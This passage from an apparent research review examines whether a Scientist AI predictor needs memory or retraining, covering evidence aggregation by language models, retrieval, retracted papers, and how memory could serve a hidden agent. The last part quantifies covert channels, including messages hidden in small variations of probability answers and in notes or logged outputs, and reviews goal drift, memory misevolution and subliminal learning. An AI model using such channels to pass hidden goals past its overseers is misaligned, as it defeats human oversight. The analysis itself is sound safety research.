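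It is less clear whether context is enough for methods. For a predictor, a method might be a way to interpret a new instrument's output. A clear procedure with worked examples often works well in context, as it did in the simulated laboratory and in Lampinen and colleagues' preliminary test of an invented mathematical procedure. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), direct edits to the weights raised accuracy on new problems from 40.8% to 59.1%, while sixteen worked solutions in context gave 67.4%. But a description is not always enough. In Epoch AI's experiment, Claude Fable 5 could not match the published SDPO result even when given the paper. A laboratory can test for this by holding back some combinations of conditions and checking how well the predictor handles them from the examples it has. If accuracy stays low as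 examples accumulate, the laboratory has a reason to retrain.

Material supplied at query time works better for new concepts that someone has already put into words. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the model could reason about invented categories from definitions and examples in its context. A concept that nobody has formulated is harder. It may exist only as a faint regularity across thousands of measurements, and a retrieval system cannot search for an idea that nobody has described. A frozen network can find some such patterns in context, but only those that its training prepared it to represent, as Feder and Urbanke showed with scrambled sequences.

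Xu and colleagues propose a test that would bear on both methods and concepts. A system would be given new ideas one at a time over many sessions, and researchers would then ask it about combinations it had never seen. They would compare retrieved examples, retrieved rules, weight updates and a mixture of these, with the same data and computing budget for each. Xu and colleagues say their claim about performance would be false for any field in which a frozen system consistently matched the updated ones.

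## Does evidence supplied at query time add up correctly?

Evidence supplied at query time adds up correctly only if all the relevant results reach the model and the model gives each one the right weight. Searches often return only a handful of documents, which is enough when one of them settles the question but not when the case rests on many weak results. When a prompt gives the reliability of every report and identifies the reports that share a source, the best language models combine the evidence with almost no error. They do worse on real scientific results, which rarely come with that information.

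### Fifty weak studies

Suppose that fifty independent studies each favour a hypothesis by a factor of 1.2. That means each result was 1.2 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, for example 60% against 50%. One such study should hardly change anyone's mind. But if the prior odds are 1 to 10, all fifty together give

(1/10) × 1.2^50 ≈ 910,

or odds of about 910 to 1. A search that returns five of the studies gives (1/10) × 1.2^5 ≈ 0.25, or odds of about 1 to 4, a probability near 20%. The network could update perfectly on those five and still call the hypothesis improbable when the literature has all but established it.

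One remedy is for ordinary code to keep a running total outside the network. Each study adds ln 1.2, about 0.18, to the logarithm of the odds, and the scaffold can include the sum in the query. This works if the studies are independent, but studies often share a cell line, a reagent or a piece of analysis software. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard correction. If any two studies' errors have correlation ρ, and the errors are bell-shaped and equally large, then k studies are worth only

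k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, fifty studies that agree are worth about 8.5, and no number of them is ever worth more than 10.

Study quality also affects how much each positive report should count. Suppose that one paper in five would have reported a positive result whatever the experiment showed. The probability of a positive report is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.60 if it is false, so each study's factor falls from 1.2 to 1.13.

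| What the calculation includes | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 independent studies | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 25 independent studies | 9.5 to 1 | 91% |
| 50 independent studies | 910 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 50 studies, one in five unreliable | 52 to 1 | 98% |
| 50 studies with correlation 0.02 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 50 studies with correlation 0.1 | 1 to 2 | 32% |

A summary that reads "fifty studies, all mildly positive" fits the last four rows equally well. Summaries and running totals therefore fix the retrieval problem only if somebody has recorded how good the studies are and what they share. The total can be corrected later only if the code has also stored each study's factor. For example, if ten of the fifty independent studies turn out to have used a faulty assay, the code can divide the original 910 to 1 by 1.2^10 and get 147 to 1.

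Someone also has to supply the factors, and small errors in them compound. If a model read each study as 1.1 instead of 1.2, the final odds would be about 12 to 1, and at 1.3 they would be about 50,000 to 1. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that keeps such a total. Asking its language model directly for the strength of a piece of evidence produced inflated estimates that often pointed the wrong way. It worked better to have the model score how well the evidence fits each outcome from 0 to 10, then add 0.5 to both scores and take the ratio. Scores of 6 and 5 give a factor of 1.18, while 7 and 5 give 1.36, so a one-point error repeated fifty times would greatly change the final odds.

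### How well do language models weigh evidence?

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of the success-rate example on seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models saw up to 100 coin flips and gave a probability of heads for the next one. Their answers usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. A memoryless predictor would need the whole sequence in one prompt. Answers in that format differed visibly from those given when the models saw one flip per turn, mainly in the smaller models. The larger models were poorly calibrated in both formats.

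These models are now old, and newer ones can do far better. Shao and colleagues built artificial cases in which two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. Each source's three reports range from independent to exact copies, so three that agree can be worth as much as three independent reports or as little as one. The prompt included all these numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but one or two of 2,976 cases.

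Cheaper models, which ran without extended reasoning, erred in both directions. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, treating three exact copies of a report as 2.9 independent reports, while GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed near the prior. A common safeguard is to tell the model to count each source once, but this discards real evidence when a source's reports are partly independent. When reports were fully independent, the instruction made Opus 5.5 and Sol less accurate, adding about a third of the task's unavoidable error. It helped Haiku when the reports were copies.

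Shao and colleagues also tried describing the dependence in words instead of giving the exact numbers. Opus 5.5 then matched the exact posterior in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 when they had the numbers. These counts overstate the failure, because nobody could match a posterior exactly without the numbers behind it. In one setting, Opus 5.5 counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 independent ones when the right figure was 1.70, a fairly small error. But a laboratory reading the literature would usually have even less information than a verbal description provides.

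The way software divides evidence into records can matter as much as the evidence. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence, either as one record or as four. Splitting one source into four records raised its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. They also prove that no method can always recover the right grouping from the text alone, because identical text can come from related sources in one case and unrelated sources in another, so someone has to record how the sources are related before the model reads the evidence.

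The benchmark in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to ordinary scientific work. It contains 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain cancer cell line. For each hypothesis, the model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the direct test supported it. Half of the hypotheses are true, so always answering 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not significantly beat that score, although both were fairly good at ranking more likely hypotheses above less likely ones.

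The models' probabilities were generally too low. This may be partly because the benchmark was balanced, whereas most drugs leave most genes unchanged, so a low starting probability is sensible outside the test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

Igoe and colleagues also measured the size of each update separately from the starting point. Every model they tested overreacted to single results. An untrained open model answering without reasoning did worst, with updates about eight times too large on the logarithmic scale. An update twice too large on that scale would treat a factor of 1.2 as 1.44, and five such studies would then raise the probability to 38% instead of 20%.

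Training the open model with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities nearly removed the overreaction in one version. Another version had the best overall forecasts but still gave extra weight to evidence it saw early. The order effect changed the odds by a factor of about 1.26, more than one study does in the fifty-study example. Such training uses only results already on record, so it seems compatible with the rule that a Scientist AI must not learn from the consequences of its answers.

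### Full history, retrieval and structured memory

More evidence in the context does not always help, even when it fits easily. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues studied this in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) using AutoDiscovery, which proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them by running code, and looks for results that surprise a language model. To estimate the probability the model gives a hypothesis, the system asks it several times to choose among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scores the answers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and averages the scores. For example, three answers of "maybe true" and one of "uncertain" give 0.69. A hypothesis counts as surprising if the experiment moves the average by at least 0.3.

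The original system ignored its earlier experiments when it asked for the starting probability. It could therefore be surprised again and again by variations on one finding. Out of 200 hypotheses in a run, an average of 85.1 were surprising. Agarwal and colleagues then gave the model, GPT-5-mini, its earlier hypotheses together with the probabilities it had assigned after testing them. They compared three ways of supplying this history:

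| Earlier results in the context | Surprising hypotheses per run | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | – |
| The 25 most similar | 53.3 | 31.8 |
| All of them | 56.9 | 28.2 |
| Selected by Mem0, a structured memory system | 61.6 | 23.5 |

Retrieving the 25 most similar results worked best, removing 53.5% of the original surprises. It also sometimes misled the model, creating new surprises equal to 16% of the original number.

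In longer runs of 800 experiments, supplying the full history produced about 23 additional surprising hypotheses compared with retrieving 25 results. It used 8.45 times as many tokens, but the increase was only about 12,000 tokens, far below the limits of current models. Retrieving five results worked about as well as retrieving 25, while retrieving one or 50 worked less well. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a related decline in games with hidden information, where models' updates became less Bayesian as play went on.

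Agarwal and colleagues did not test any method that updates the weights, because they had no access to the weights of the commercial models they used. Their experiment therefore can't show whether training on the earlier results would have done better than retrieval, a comparison they leave to future work.

Their measure also scores a starting probability as better when it is closer to the model's own later judgement, even if that judgement is wrong. The task suits retrieval, because hypotheses about one dataset tend to have a few closely related earlier results that nearly answer them. Human experts partly confirmed this. Shown the five most similar earlier results, they judged past evidence informative for 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. Five results would be far too few if the evidence were spread across fifty weak studies.

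### When the context contradicts the weights

An exact Bayesian reasoner uses its old posterior as the prior for new evidence and gives it full weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight language models give their priors. They found that a model's final odds between two answers roughly equal its original odds raised to some power, multiplied by a factor for the new evidence. Bayes' rule requires a power of 1. On arithmetic problems, nine models had powers between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their original odds too little weight.

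Suppose a model raises its prior odds to the power 0.4, starts with prior odds of 1 to 10, and reads five of the fifty studies. The discount changes the prior odds to 1 to 2.5, and the five studies, if the model weighs them perfectly, bring the odds to about 1 to 1. The model answers 50%, where the full prior would have given 20%. In this example 50% is closer to the truth, but only because the prior was wrong. If the low prior had rested on a thousand good experiments in D_n, the same discount would discard much of that evidence whenever a query included something new. The arithmetic result may not carry over to judgements about scientific literature, which Kawada and Kellis did not measure in the same way.

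The wider experiments covered twelve models and eight subjects, including genetics and molecular biology. Models often adopted a proposed answer that they had correctly rejected when asked to check it separately. They did so in 93% to 100% of cases in logic problems and up to 99.4% in scientific ones. Wrong answers were more likely to persuade a model when they matched mistakes it already tended to make. The same evidence could help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model was more often right without it. A scaffold that fetches more documents for a better predictor could therefore make the predictor less accurate, unless the documents are more accurate than the predictor's own answers.

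Evidence can also be counted twice when the context repeats what is already in the weights. Suppose all fifty studies were in D_n, so the odds from the weights are 910 to 1, and a search then returns five of them. An exact reasoner would leave the odds unchanged because it already had those records, but a network that treated them as new would raise the odds to about 2,260 to 1. The store should therefore mark which records were in the training data, so that the scaffold can leave them out or flag them.

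### Retracted papers and recorded claims

Scientific collections also contain papers that turned out to be wrong. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of public attention. Journals had withdrawn all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models recognised between 12% and 18% of the papers as retracted, and their explanations for the retractions they recognised were often wrong.

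The models made only 55 mistaken retraction claims in a check of about 34,000 valid articles. That collection included three papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models identified these in eight of nine attempts. Three papers are a tiny sample, but a label on a document in the context plausibly works much better than a notice the model read once in training.

Deleting a retracted paper from an external store also does not remove what the weights retain from it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a 7-billion-parameter model still confidently presenting findings that later corrections had overturned.

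The Scientist AI design addresses this in its first stage by recording each paper as a claim by its authors. Bengio and colleagues call this step epistemic contextualization and apply it even to published theories that most scientists accept. Each claim carries its source, venue and date, which should let the predictor learn how reliable different sources are. For every record that someone wrote x, the training must also consider "x is true" as one possible explanation. Other explanations could be fraud, error or a wish to please a funder.

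A retraction then requires no deletion. It adds a record that the journal withdrew the paper in 2023, and the record that a group reported x in 2021 stays true. The probability of x should fall, along with the probabilities of results that depended on it. In the fifty-study example, treating reports as claims lowers the odds from 910:1 to 52:1.

However, the required details do not include shared materials, so two laboratories that bought the same contaminated cells would appear independent unless the supplier appeared in another record. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the conversion will sometimes make mistakes, and they recommend data-quality checks and more cautious answers where it matters.

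It is unclear whether a network would discount claims correctly. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 model configurations on short everyday situations. One version of the prompt introduced new information with "Here is something else you learned" and the other with "Someone said that". In 13 configurations, the "Someone said that" version moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less, compared with overall movements of 16 to 29 points. In several configurations it also moved the probability the wrong way more often. The test doesn't define how large the discount should be, and "someone" is a much vaguer source than a named laboratory, so the result shows that models respond to the wording but not that they respond well.

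### When a curated store can stand in for retraining

A store works best for questions that people can specify in advance. To learn whether one compound blocks one enzyme, a laboratory can list the relevant studies, record their quality and what they share, and have code combine them. Repeated fine-tuning would be a poor way to keep such answers up to date. It can make a model forget facts and, according to a benchmark study that Hou and colleagues cite, weaken its instruction-following and safety training.

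The store is much less useful if the predictor cannot evaluate individual studies. Igoe and colleagues trained a classifier on two of their three fields and tested it on the third. It achieved 26% to 70% of the performance of a classifier trained on all three. Its probabilities were still on a sensible scale, but it lacked the knowledge to rank hypotheses in the new field. Training on the field supplied that knowledge, which adding more studies to the store would not do.

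Each new question also requires somebody to assess every relevant study again, because a factor of 1.2 for one hypothesis does not show how the same study bears on another. With 1,000 hypotheses and fifty studies, that means 50,000 assessments, and more if each one has to take account of earlier studies. Retraining could in principle spread the effect of a result or a retraction across all the questions it bears on, including those nobody thought to list.

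Retraining does not guarantee that a model will use evidence correctly. The training data for the models in Thelwall's test probably included the retraction notices, yet the models missed most of the retractions. Before deciding whether to retrain, a developer can have the scaffold ask the predictor for the weight of each study in turn, given the earlier ones, and compare the combined result with the predictor's answer when all the studies are in its context. If the two disagree, the network is not adding up the evidence consistently, and a larger store will not fix that. If they agree with each other but not with later experiments, the fault is more likely in the weights or the records.

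## What does each form of added memory give back to a hidden agent?

A hidden agent gains most from memory that the predictor writes, that lasts for many queries and that people can't easily check. Weight changes during use and the model's own notes come closest to this. Evidence that people choose and store helps a hidden agent much less, even in far larger amounts. Scheduled retraining falls in between, depending mainly on whether the predictor's own answers enter the next version's training data.

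A stateless predictor with a hidden goal could still act on it through a fixed habit, such as understating the risk whenever a question seemed to come from a hospital. But it couldn't keep track of which false answers it had given, or change tactics when one failed. It would also have trouble passing its goal to the next version if developers trained that version from scratch. Memory can restore these abilities.

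### Eight kinds of memory compared

Kinds of memory differ in who writes to them, whether the predictor's own outputs enter them, how long they last, how many bits they hold and whether people can read them. The predictor can leave itself a message only if its outputs enter the memory somehow. The memory's lifetime limits how long a plan can run, and its size limits how detailed the plan can be. If people can read the memory, they might notice such a message.

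The sizes below are upper limits that assume 16 bits per token, enough to pick any token from a vocabulary of about 65,000.

| Memory | Who writes to it | Do the predictor's outputs enter? | How long it lasts | Most it could hold | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh query | The user | Only if the user pastes them in | One query | 200 bytes in 100 tokens | Yes |
| Long context from a user | The user and the documents' authors | Only if the user includes them | One query | 2 MB in a million tokens | Yes, but few would read it all |
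| Read-only evidence, fixed search rule | Curators | Not if curators keep them out | Until curators remove it | Any size, but a query sees only what fits | Yes |
| Search rule that learns | A training program | Indirectly, if it learns from how people used the answers | Until someone resets it | 1 MB for 8-bit scores on a million documents | Poorly |
| Notes the model writes | The model | Yes | Until someone deletes them | Any size | Yes, if they are plain text |
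| Weight changes during use | A training program | Usually | Until someone resets the weights | 14 GB for 7 billion 16-bit weights | No |
| Scheduled retraining | Developers, who choose the dataset | Only if developers admit them | Across versions | 1.25 MB from a million 10-bit answers | The dataset, but not the weights |
| Continuous retraining | An automatic pipeline | Usually, at least through their effects | Indefinitely | Grows with every answer | Data arrive too fast for careful checks |

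Size alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a form of memory is. A user's long context can hold more than a million logged answers, but the user chooses what goes into it, and it disappears after one query.

### Evidence that people control

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues granted that a hidden agent might rebuild a sense of its situation from a fresh query, even with no stored memory, if the question mentions the date, a safety test or something the predictor said last week. They suggest leaving any reference to the AI out of the query. Where that isn't possible, the query can stipulate that the AI has no connection to the outside world, and the predictor then gives probabilities for that imaginary case. The stipulation makes little difference for a question about a melting point. It matters more when the answer will affect the outcome, as with a published forecast of a drug shortage that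 might set off panic buying.

A long context contains more clues, and if it includes the predictor's earlier answers, the user acts as its memory. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a goal can be passed on this way. Language models ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages in the simulation pressed them to favour low emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its instructions over 30 steps, while the newer models barely drifted. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 steps, several adopted its drift, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

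In another of their tests, each model built up its own history by pursuing profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its instructions to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal, while a version of Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched. The result shows that a transcript can outweigh current instructions. It doesn't show that a predictor would carry a hidden goal through its context, because these models are about a year old and were agents with openly stated goals.

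Read-only evidence with a fixed search rule is safer, because the predictor can't add to it. The predictor could still read news articles about itself in the collection. It might also write the search terms, and its outputs would then influence what it saw, but only for that query unless software saved the searches. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues permits search only if each tool call reduces the predictor's approximation error on the current query and the result enters only as context. New documents must first go through the step that separates claims from facts.

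### When the search rule learns

A search rule can become a memory even if the documents never change. Suppose software raises a document's score whenever users approve of an answer that drew on it. After a million queries, the scores record which documents led to answers people liked. A predictor inclined to flatter would receive more and more of the documents that support flattering answers, even though its weights never changed.

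Some systems built for agents already do this. The survey *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that gives each stored experience a learned value and updates it during use, and another that trains its retrieval rule by reinforcement learning. Under the conditions in the 2026 Scientist AI paper, a learned component that picks tool calls should judge a call by whether it improves the predictor's training objective, not by what happened afterwards. Developers could meet that condition by training the search rule on D_n and freezing it until the next release. Its scores would then be one more set of frozen weights, and the rule would be slow to adjust when a new database became useful.

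### Notes the model writes

Notes let a predictor carry out a plan over many queries. To continue a deceptive strategy on Friday, it would need a record such as "the operator accepted the low estimate on Monday." Such a note need not look suspicious, since "estimate accepted" could mean the same thing to the model.

The way software selects notes can lead to harmful behaviour even if the agent has no plan. Many agents save their successful runs and copy them when a similar task comes up. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls the resulting change in behaviour memory misevolution when it is harmful. Saving whatever earned good feedback selects behaviour by its consequences. Consequence-invariant training forbids this kind of selection in the weights, but here it happens in a text file.

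*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that accumulating memory weakened agents' safety behaviour. In one experiment, the rate of unsafe behaviour was zero for every model without memory. In a service scenario, the agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a short trial of a memory system could miss the problem.

In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 turns of conversation with six models and three memory systems. Some of the users' questions contained prejudiced remarks, such as blaming a setback on a colleague's nationality. Every 20 turns, the researchers asked the model for decisions about people who differed only in a trait such as race or age. The models' bias grew over time and spread to kinds of prejudice unrelated to the remarks. Because the prejudice came from the users, keeping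 the model's own outputs out of memory would not have been enough to prevent this increase.

In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) studied bias that came from an agent's own work. One agent's evaluator preferred long answers, and the agent's chosen answers went into a shared memory. With an older DeepSeek model, later agents that read this memory also wrote longer answers, although nothing rewarded them for it. The effect was detectable even when only 20% of the memories were biased. It did not appear in a newer DeepSeek model or in a single exploratory run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A bias towards citing authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. This was a small study by one researcher, but it suggests that the problem depends heavily on the model and the bias.

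Stored preferences can also affect what a system does. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents with no memory, neutral memories and memories of a user's bias, such as an eagerness to save money. The biased memories shifted the settings the agents chose for their tools. The neutral condition separates the effect of a memory's content from the effect of having any memory at all. A test of a predictor with notes would need the same control.

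All these experiments used language models trained to imitate people or to follow instructions. A predictor close to the true posterior should discount a note from an unreliable source, as it would any other claim.

### Weight changes and continuous retraining

Weight changes during use are harder to inspect than notes, because a person can read notes but not a change to a billion weights. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes text records as external memory and weights as internal. Test-time training that resets after each input is much like a long context. If the weight changes persist, the predictor has the lasting internal state that the Scientist AI design tries to rule out.

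Continuous retraining lets the effects of a predictor's forecasts feed back into its weights. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a reagent will run short, and laboratories respond by buying up the stock. Within hours, the shortage is in the training data. Because the forecast came true, training on that record hardly changes the weights, whereas a failed forecast would have altered them. Over thousands of such updates, training tends to preserve weights that produce self-fulfilling forecasts, even if the dataset contains no log of the predictor's answers.

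Scheduled retraining from random weights removes that pressure. The new network learns from a fixed set of records and is not rewarded for how an earlier network influenced them. The shortage still appears in the data, but as an event to explain. Retraining from the old weights is an intermediate case, because behavior learned by the earlier version may persist.

### A million logged answers

Developers might want to add the predictor's answers to the next dataset, for instance to show the new version where the old one went wrong. If they log a million answers of 10 bits each, which allows 1,024 different probabilities per answer, the old version could write at most 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) into its successor's training data. That is about 200,000 words of plain text. Including a 100-token explanation with each answer would raise the limit to about 200 megabytes.

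An honest answer uses most of those bits. But if the right answer is 50%, a predictor could give anything from 49.5% to 50.5% without anybody noticing. That range contains about ten of the 1,024 values, enough for about 3.3 bits of hidden message. The average loss of accuracy would be about 0.00002 nats per answer, compared with 0.056 for the outdated forecast in the synthesis example. A million such answers could carry about 400 kilobytes.

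A predictor with no memory could still send a message in pieces across its answers. It can't count how many answers it has given, but it could use features of each question to choose which piece to include. Each piece could contain only what was already in the predictor's weights or in that question, so without some other memory the predictor could not report what it had learned over months of use.

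A new network also has to decode anything its predecessor wrote into the data, and it has no obvious reason to do so. But research on subliminal learning shows that traits can pass between models without anyone intending it. In these experiments, a language model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on that data picks up the trait.

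Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed such a trait for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining output and repeated the process with each new copy. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

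Each model produced 30,000 lists and had to add eight numbers to each. If the numbers had up to three digits, they could carry about 2.4 million bits, a quarter of the capacity in the example above. Nobody designed a code, and the data contained no words for a reader to flag.

The trait could also be present in a model when a test of its outputs alone would miss it. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving models on every question. Adding one of these models' shifts to the original model made it mention owls, even without the prompt.

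*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student model often acquires traits that are related to the teacher's but different, so a check for one particular trait may miss them.

There are reasons to doubt that this would happen between versions of a Scientist AI. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three starting models because many of their outputs passed the filter, so the rates don't describe a typical model. They also used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to LoRA. According to Vo and colleagues, the effect disappeared in that study when the researchers trained all the weights.

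In the original experiments on subliminal learning, the two models also had to share a starting point or behave very similarly. Training each Scientist AI from new random weights would remove the shared starting point, but successive versions might still behave alike because they would be trained on nearly the same records to approximate nearly the same posterior. A warm start would also keep the shared starting point.

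Developers can close the direct route by leaving the predictor's answers out of the next dataset, so that only indirect routes through people remain. For example, a chemist might read an answer, choose an experiment and publish the result. If people consult the predictor before each of 1,000 experiments and choose from eight options each time, their choices can carry at most 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, of its influence. That is a tiny fraction of 1.25 megabytes, but a few bits that determine which experiments people run may matter more than many bits in a log. A later section covers steering through experiments.

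The 2026 rules allow observations made after release to enter a later dataset, so developers do not have to leave out an old version's answers. An old answer would presumably appear as a claim, such as "version 3 gave this a probability of 0.7". If the old version had a hidden goal, an ideal reasoner might infer it from the pattern of answers. It is untested whether a real network would explain the pattern without absorbing it. The design makes the same untested assumption about human text.

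The formal argument also has a gap here. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect, and they leave such attacks out of scope. An earlier version that shaped its successor's dataset would be carrying out this kind of attack. Bengio and colleagues reply that training doesn't reward a predictor for manipulating future data, but this depends on the earlier version having been trained as intended.

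### How much depends on statelessness?

Bengio and colleagues gave statelessness more prominence in 2025 than in 2026. Their 2025 proposal presents it as one of several barriers to agency. The others include a training objective cut off from the real world, a single correct answer to every query, questions about imaginary worlds in which the AI has no influence, and a prior that penalises theories with hidden agendas, so that ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make a theory about a thousand times less probable. Removing one of the three parts of agency should be enough, but Bengio and colleagues deliberately restricted two because agency comes in degrees and safety needs redundancy.

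The 2026 argument rests on the training process. Its main theorem bounds the probability of training a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. The second is the most that training could multiply that share. If at most one in a trillion were dangerous and training could raise this at most a thousandfold, the probability would be no more than one in a billion. Nobody can currently compute either number directly. Statelessness is part of the definition of a predictor, but neither number depends on it explicitly. The paper calls statelessness "a further mitigation" against strategies that need a persistent state.

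On this view, memory adds little risk if the training is sound. A predictor that has no preferences doesn't acquire any by reading its old answers. Its notes are just more evidence, and any agency in the surrounding system belongs to the scaffold. The 2026 design already lets the guardrail take a history of past queries as input, which could help it detect a harmful pattern that isn't visible in any single query.

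The opposing view is that statelessness matters most when training isn't sound. The paper concedes that its formal version of consequence-invariance is difficult to test from a predictor's behaviour, so developers may not know whether they have achieved it. The theorem also doesn't cover the adapted language models that will probably come first, so the remaining barriers matter more for them.

The two sides could agree on all the effects of memory and still disagree about whether to add it, because they have different estimates of p, the probability that training produced a predictor with a hidden goal. Suppose that such a predictor would cause serious harm with probability 10% without memory and 50% with it. Adding memory then raises the overall risk by 0.4p, which is 0.4 percentage points if p is 1% and 8 points if p is 20%.

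Memory may also weaken the theorem's argument that dangerous predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 risky moments for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. But if the guardrail kept shared notes, and one mistaken note, "conversations of this kind are safe", misled it every time afterwards, the harm would need only one initial error, which one predictor in 100 would make.

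That is an extreme case. Bengio and colleagues offer their figure only as an illustration, and errors in a single network are never fully independent, since they all come from the same weights. A well-trained guardrail would not trust the note so completely. But the argument depends on dangerous errors being unlikely to coincide, and memory that contains the predictor's own judgements makes them more likely to. Statelessness is therefore more important to the 2026 argument than the phrase "a further mitigation" implies.

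### Partial remedies and what they cost

Provenance records, which state where each item came from, mainly require labour and storage. Jiang and colleagues note that organising memories as graphs, with links between related items, makes this tracking easier. If version 3 proves faulty, developers can find and remove everything it wrote. But they can't use the records to identify a chemist who read version 3's answer and later wrote the same conclusion in a paper. Asking authors to declare their use of the predictor would help somewhat, but people forget.

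Excluding the predictor's outputs closes the largest direct channel, but the system must then repeat useful work the next time someone asks. Developers could make an exception for results that ordinary software can check, though most scientific judgements can't be checked this way. If a proof checker accepts the system's proof, the scaffold can store the theorem and discard the proof. A proof can be written in many ways, which leaves plenty of room for a message, but a statement posed by someone else and marked "proved" leaves almost no room for one. This fits the 2026 rules, which count proven statements and the outputs of executed programs as facts.

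If developers want to store the answers themselves, they can round them. With steps of five percentage points, an answer has 21 possible values and can carry at most 4.4 bits instead of 10. More importantly, the predictor can no longer hide a message in small variations, because any change would be at least five points. Near 50%, rounding adds only about 0.0004 nats of log loss per answer. Five-point steps work badly for rare events, where the difference between one in a thousand and one in a hundred may decide whether an action is safe, so those answers need steps on a logarithmic scale.

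Expiry dates on notes limit how long a plan can run. They do little harm to a week-long project but would hamper a three-year study of ageing in mice. A model could also evade the limit by copying an old note into a new one just before it expired, so every copy would have to keep the original expiry date. Evidence that people recorded doesn't need to expire for safety. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of when models should forget, tests for memories that leak into unrelated subjects and for memories that make a model too agreeable. Expiry would reduce both problems only if the harmful memories were the old ones.

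Readable formats rule out the most compact memory, including the compressed blocks of numbers that the Cartridges method produces. They also make contexts longer, so each query takes more compute. Readability is a weak protection on its own, as the owl experiment shows, since anyone could have read those lists of numbers. Fixed fields with a small set of allowed values leave less room for hidden messages than free text, but they omit details that nobody thought to make a field for, such as the humidity on the day of a failed synthesis.

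Having another model rewrite the notes removes some unwanted content and some of the detail. Summarising the memories cut the spread of the length bias by 84% in Liu's experiment. Ma and colleagues attached a fairness tag to each conversation before storing it, which reduced the growth of bias by more than 50% and its spread to other subjects by more than 40%. A general instruction to be fair had a small effect that soon wore off. Both remedies targeted a bias that the researchers had planted and could describe, which would not be true of a hidden goal.

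Tests of these remedies should also measure how much of memory's benefit they remove. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) does this for personal assistants, counting a failure both when a stored preference distorts a factual answer and when the assistant ignores a preference it should have used. A version for science could plant some false notes and some valuable ones, then compare a predictor that has filtered notes with one that has none. If the filtered notes gave no better predictions than read-only evidence with a fixed search rule, they would not be worth the extra risk.

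## How much does science gain when the predictor helps choose the experiments?

Choosing each experiment based on earlier results can cut the number needed from about 1,500 to ten in an ideal case, and by a factor of about six in typical laboratory benchmarks. A predictor with frozen weights can provide much of this gain if it receives every new result before the next choice. The gain shrinks when measurements are noisy or many experiments run at once, and it can vanish when the true theory is not among those the predictor considers.

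### How much a test should teach

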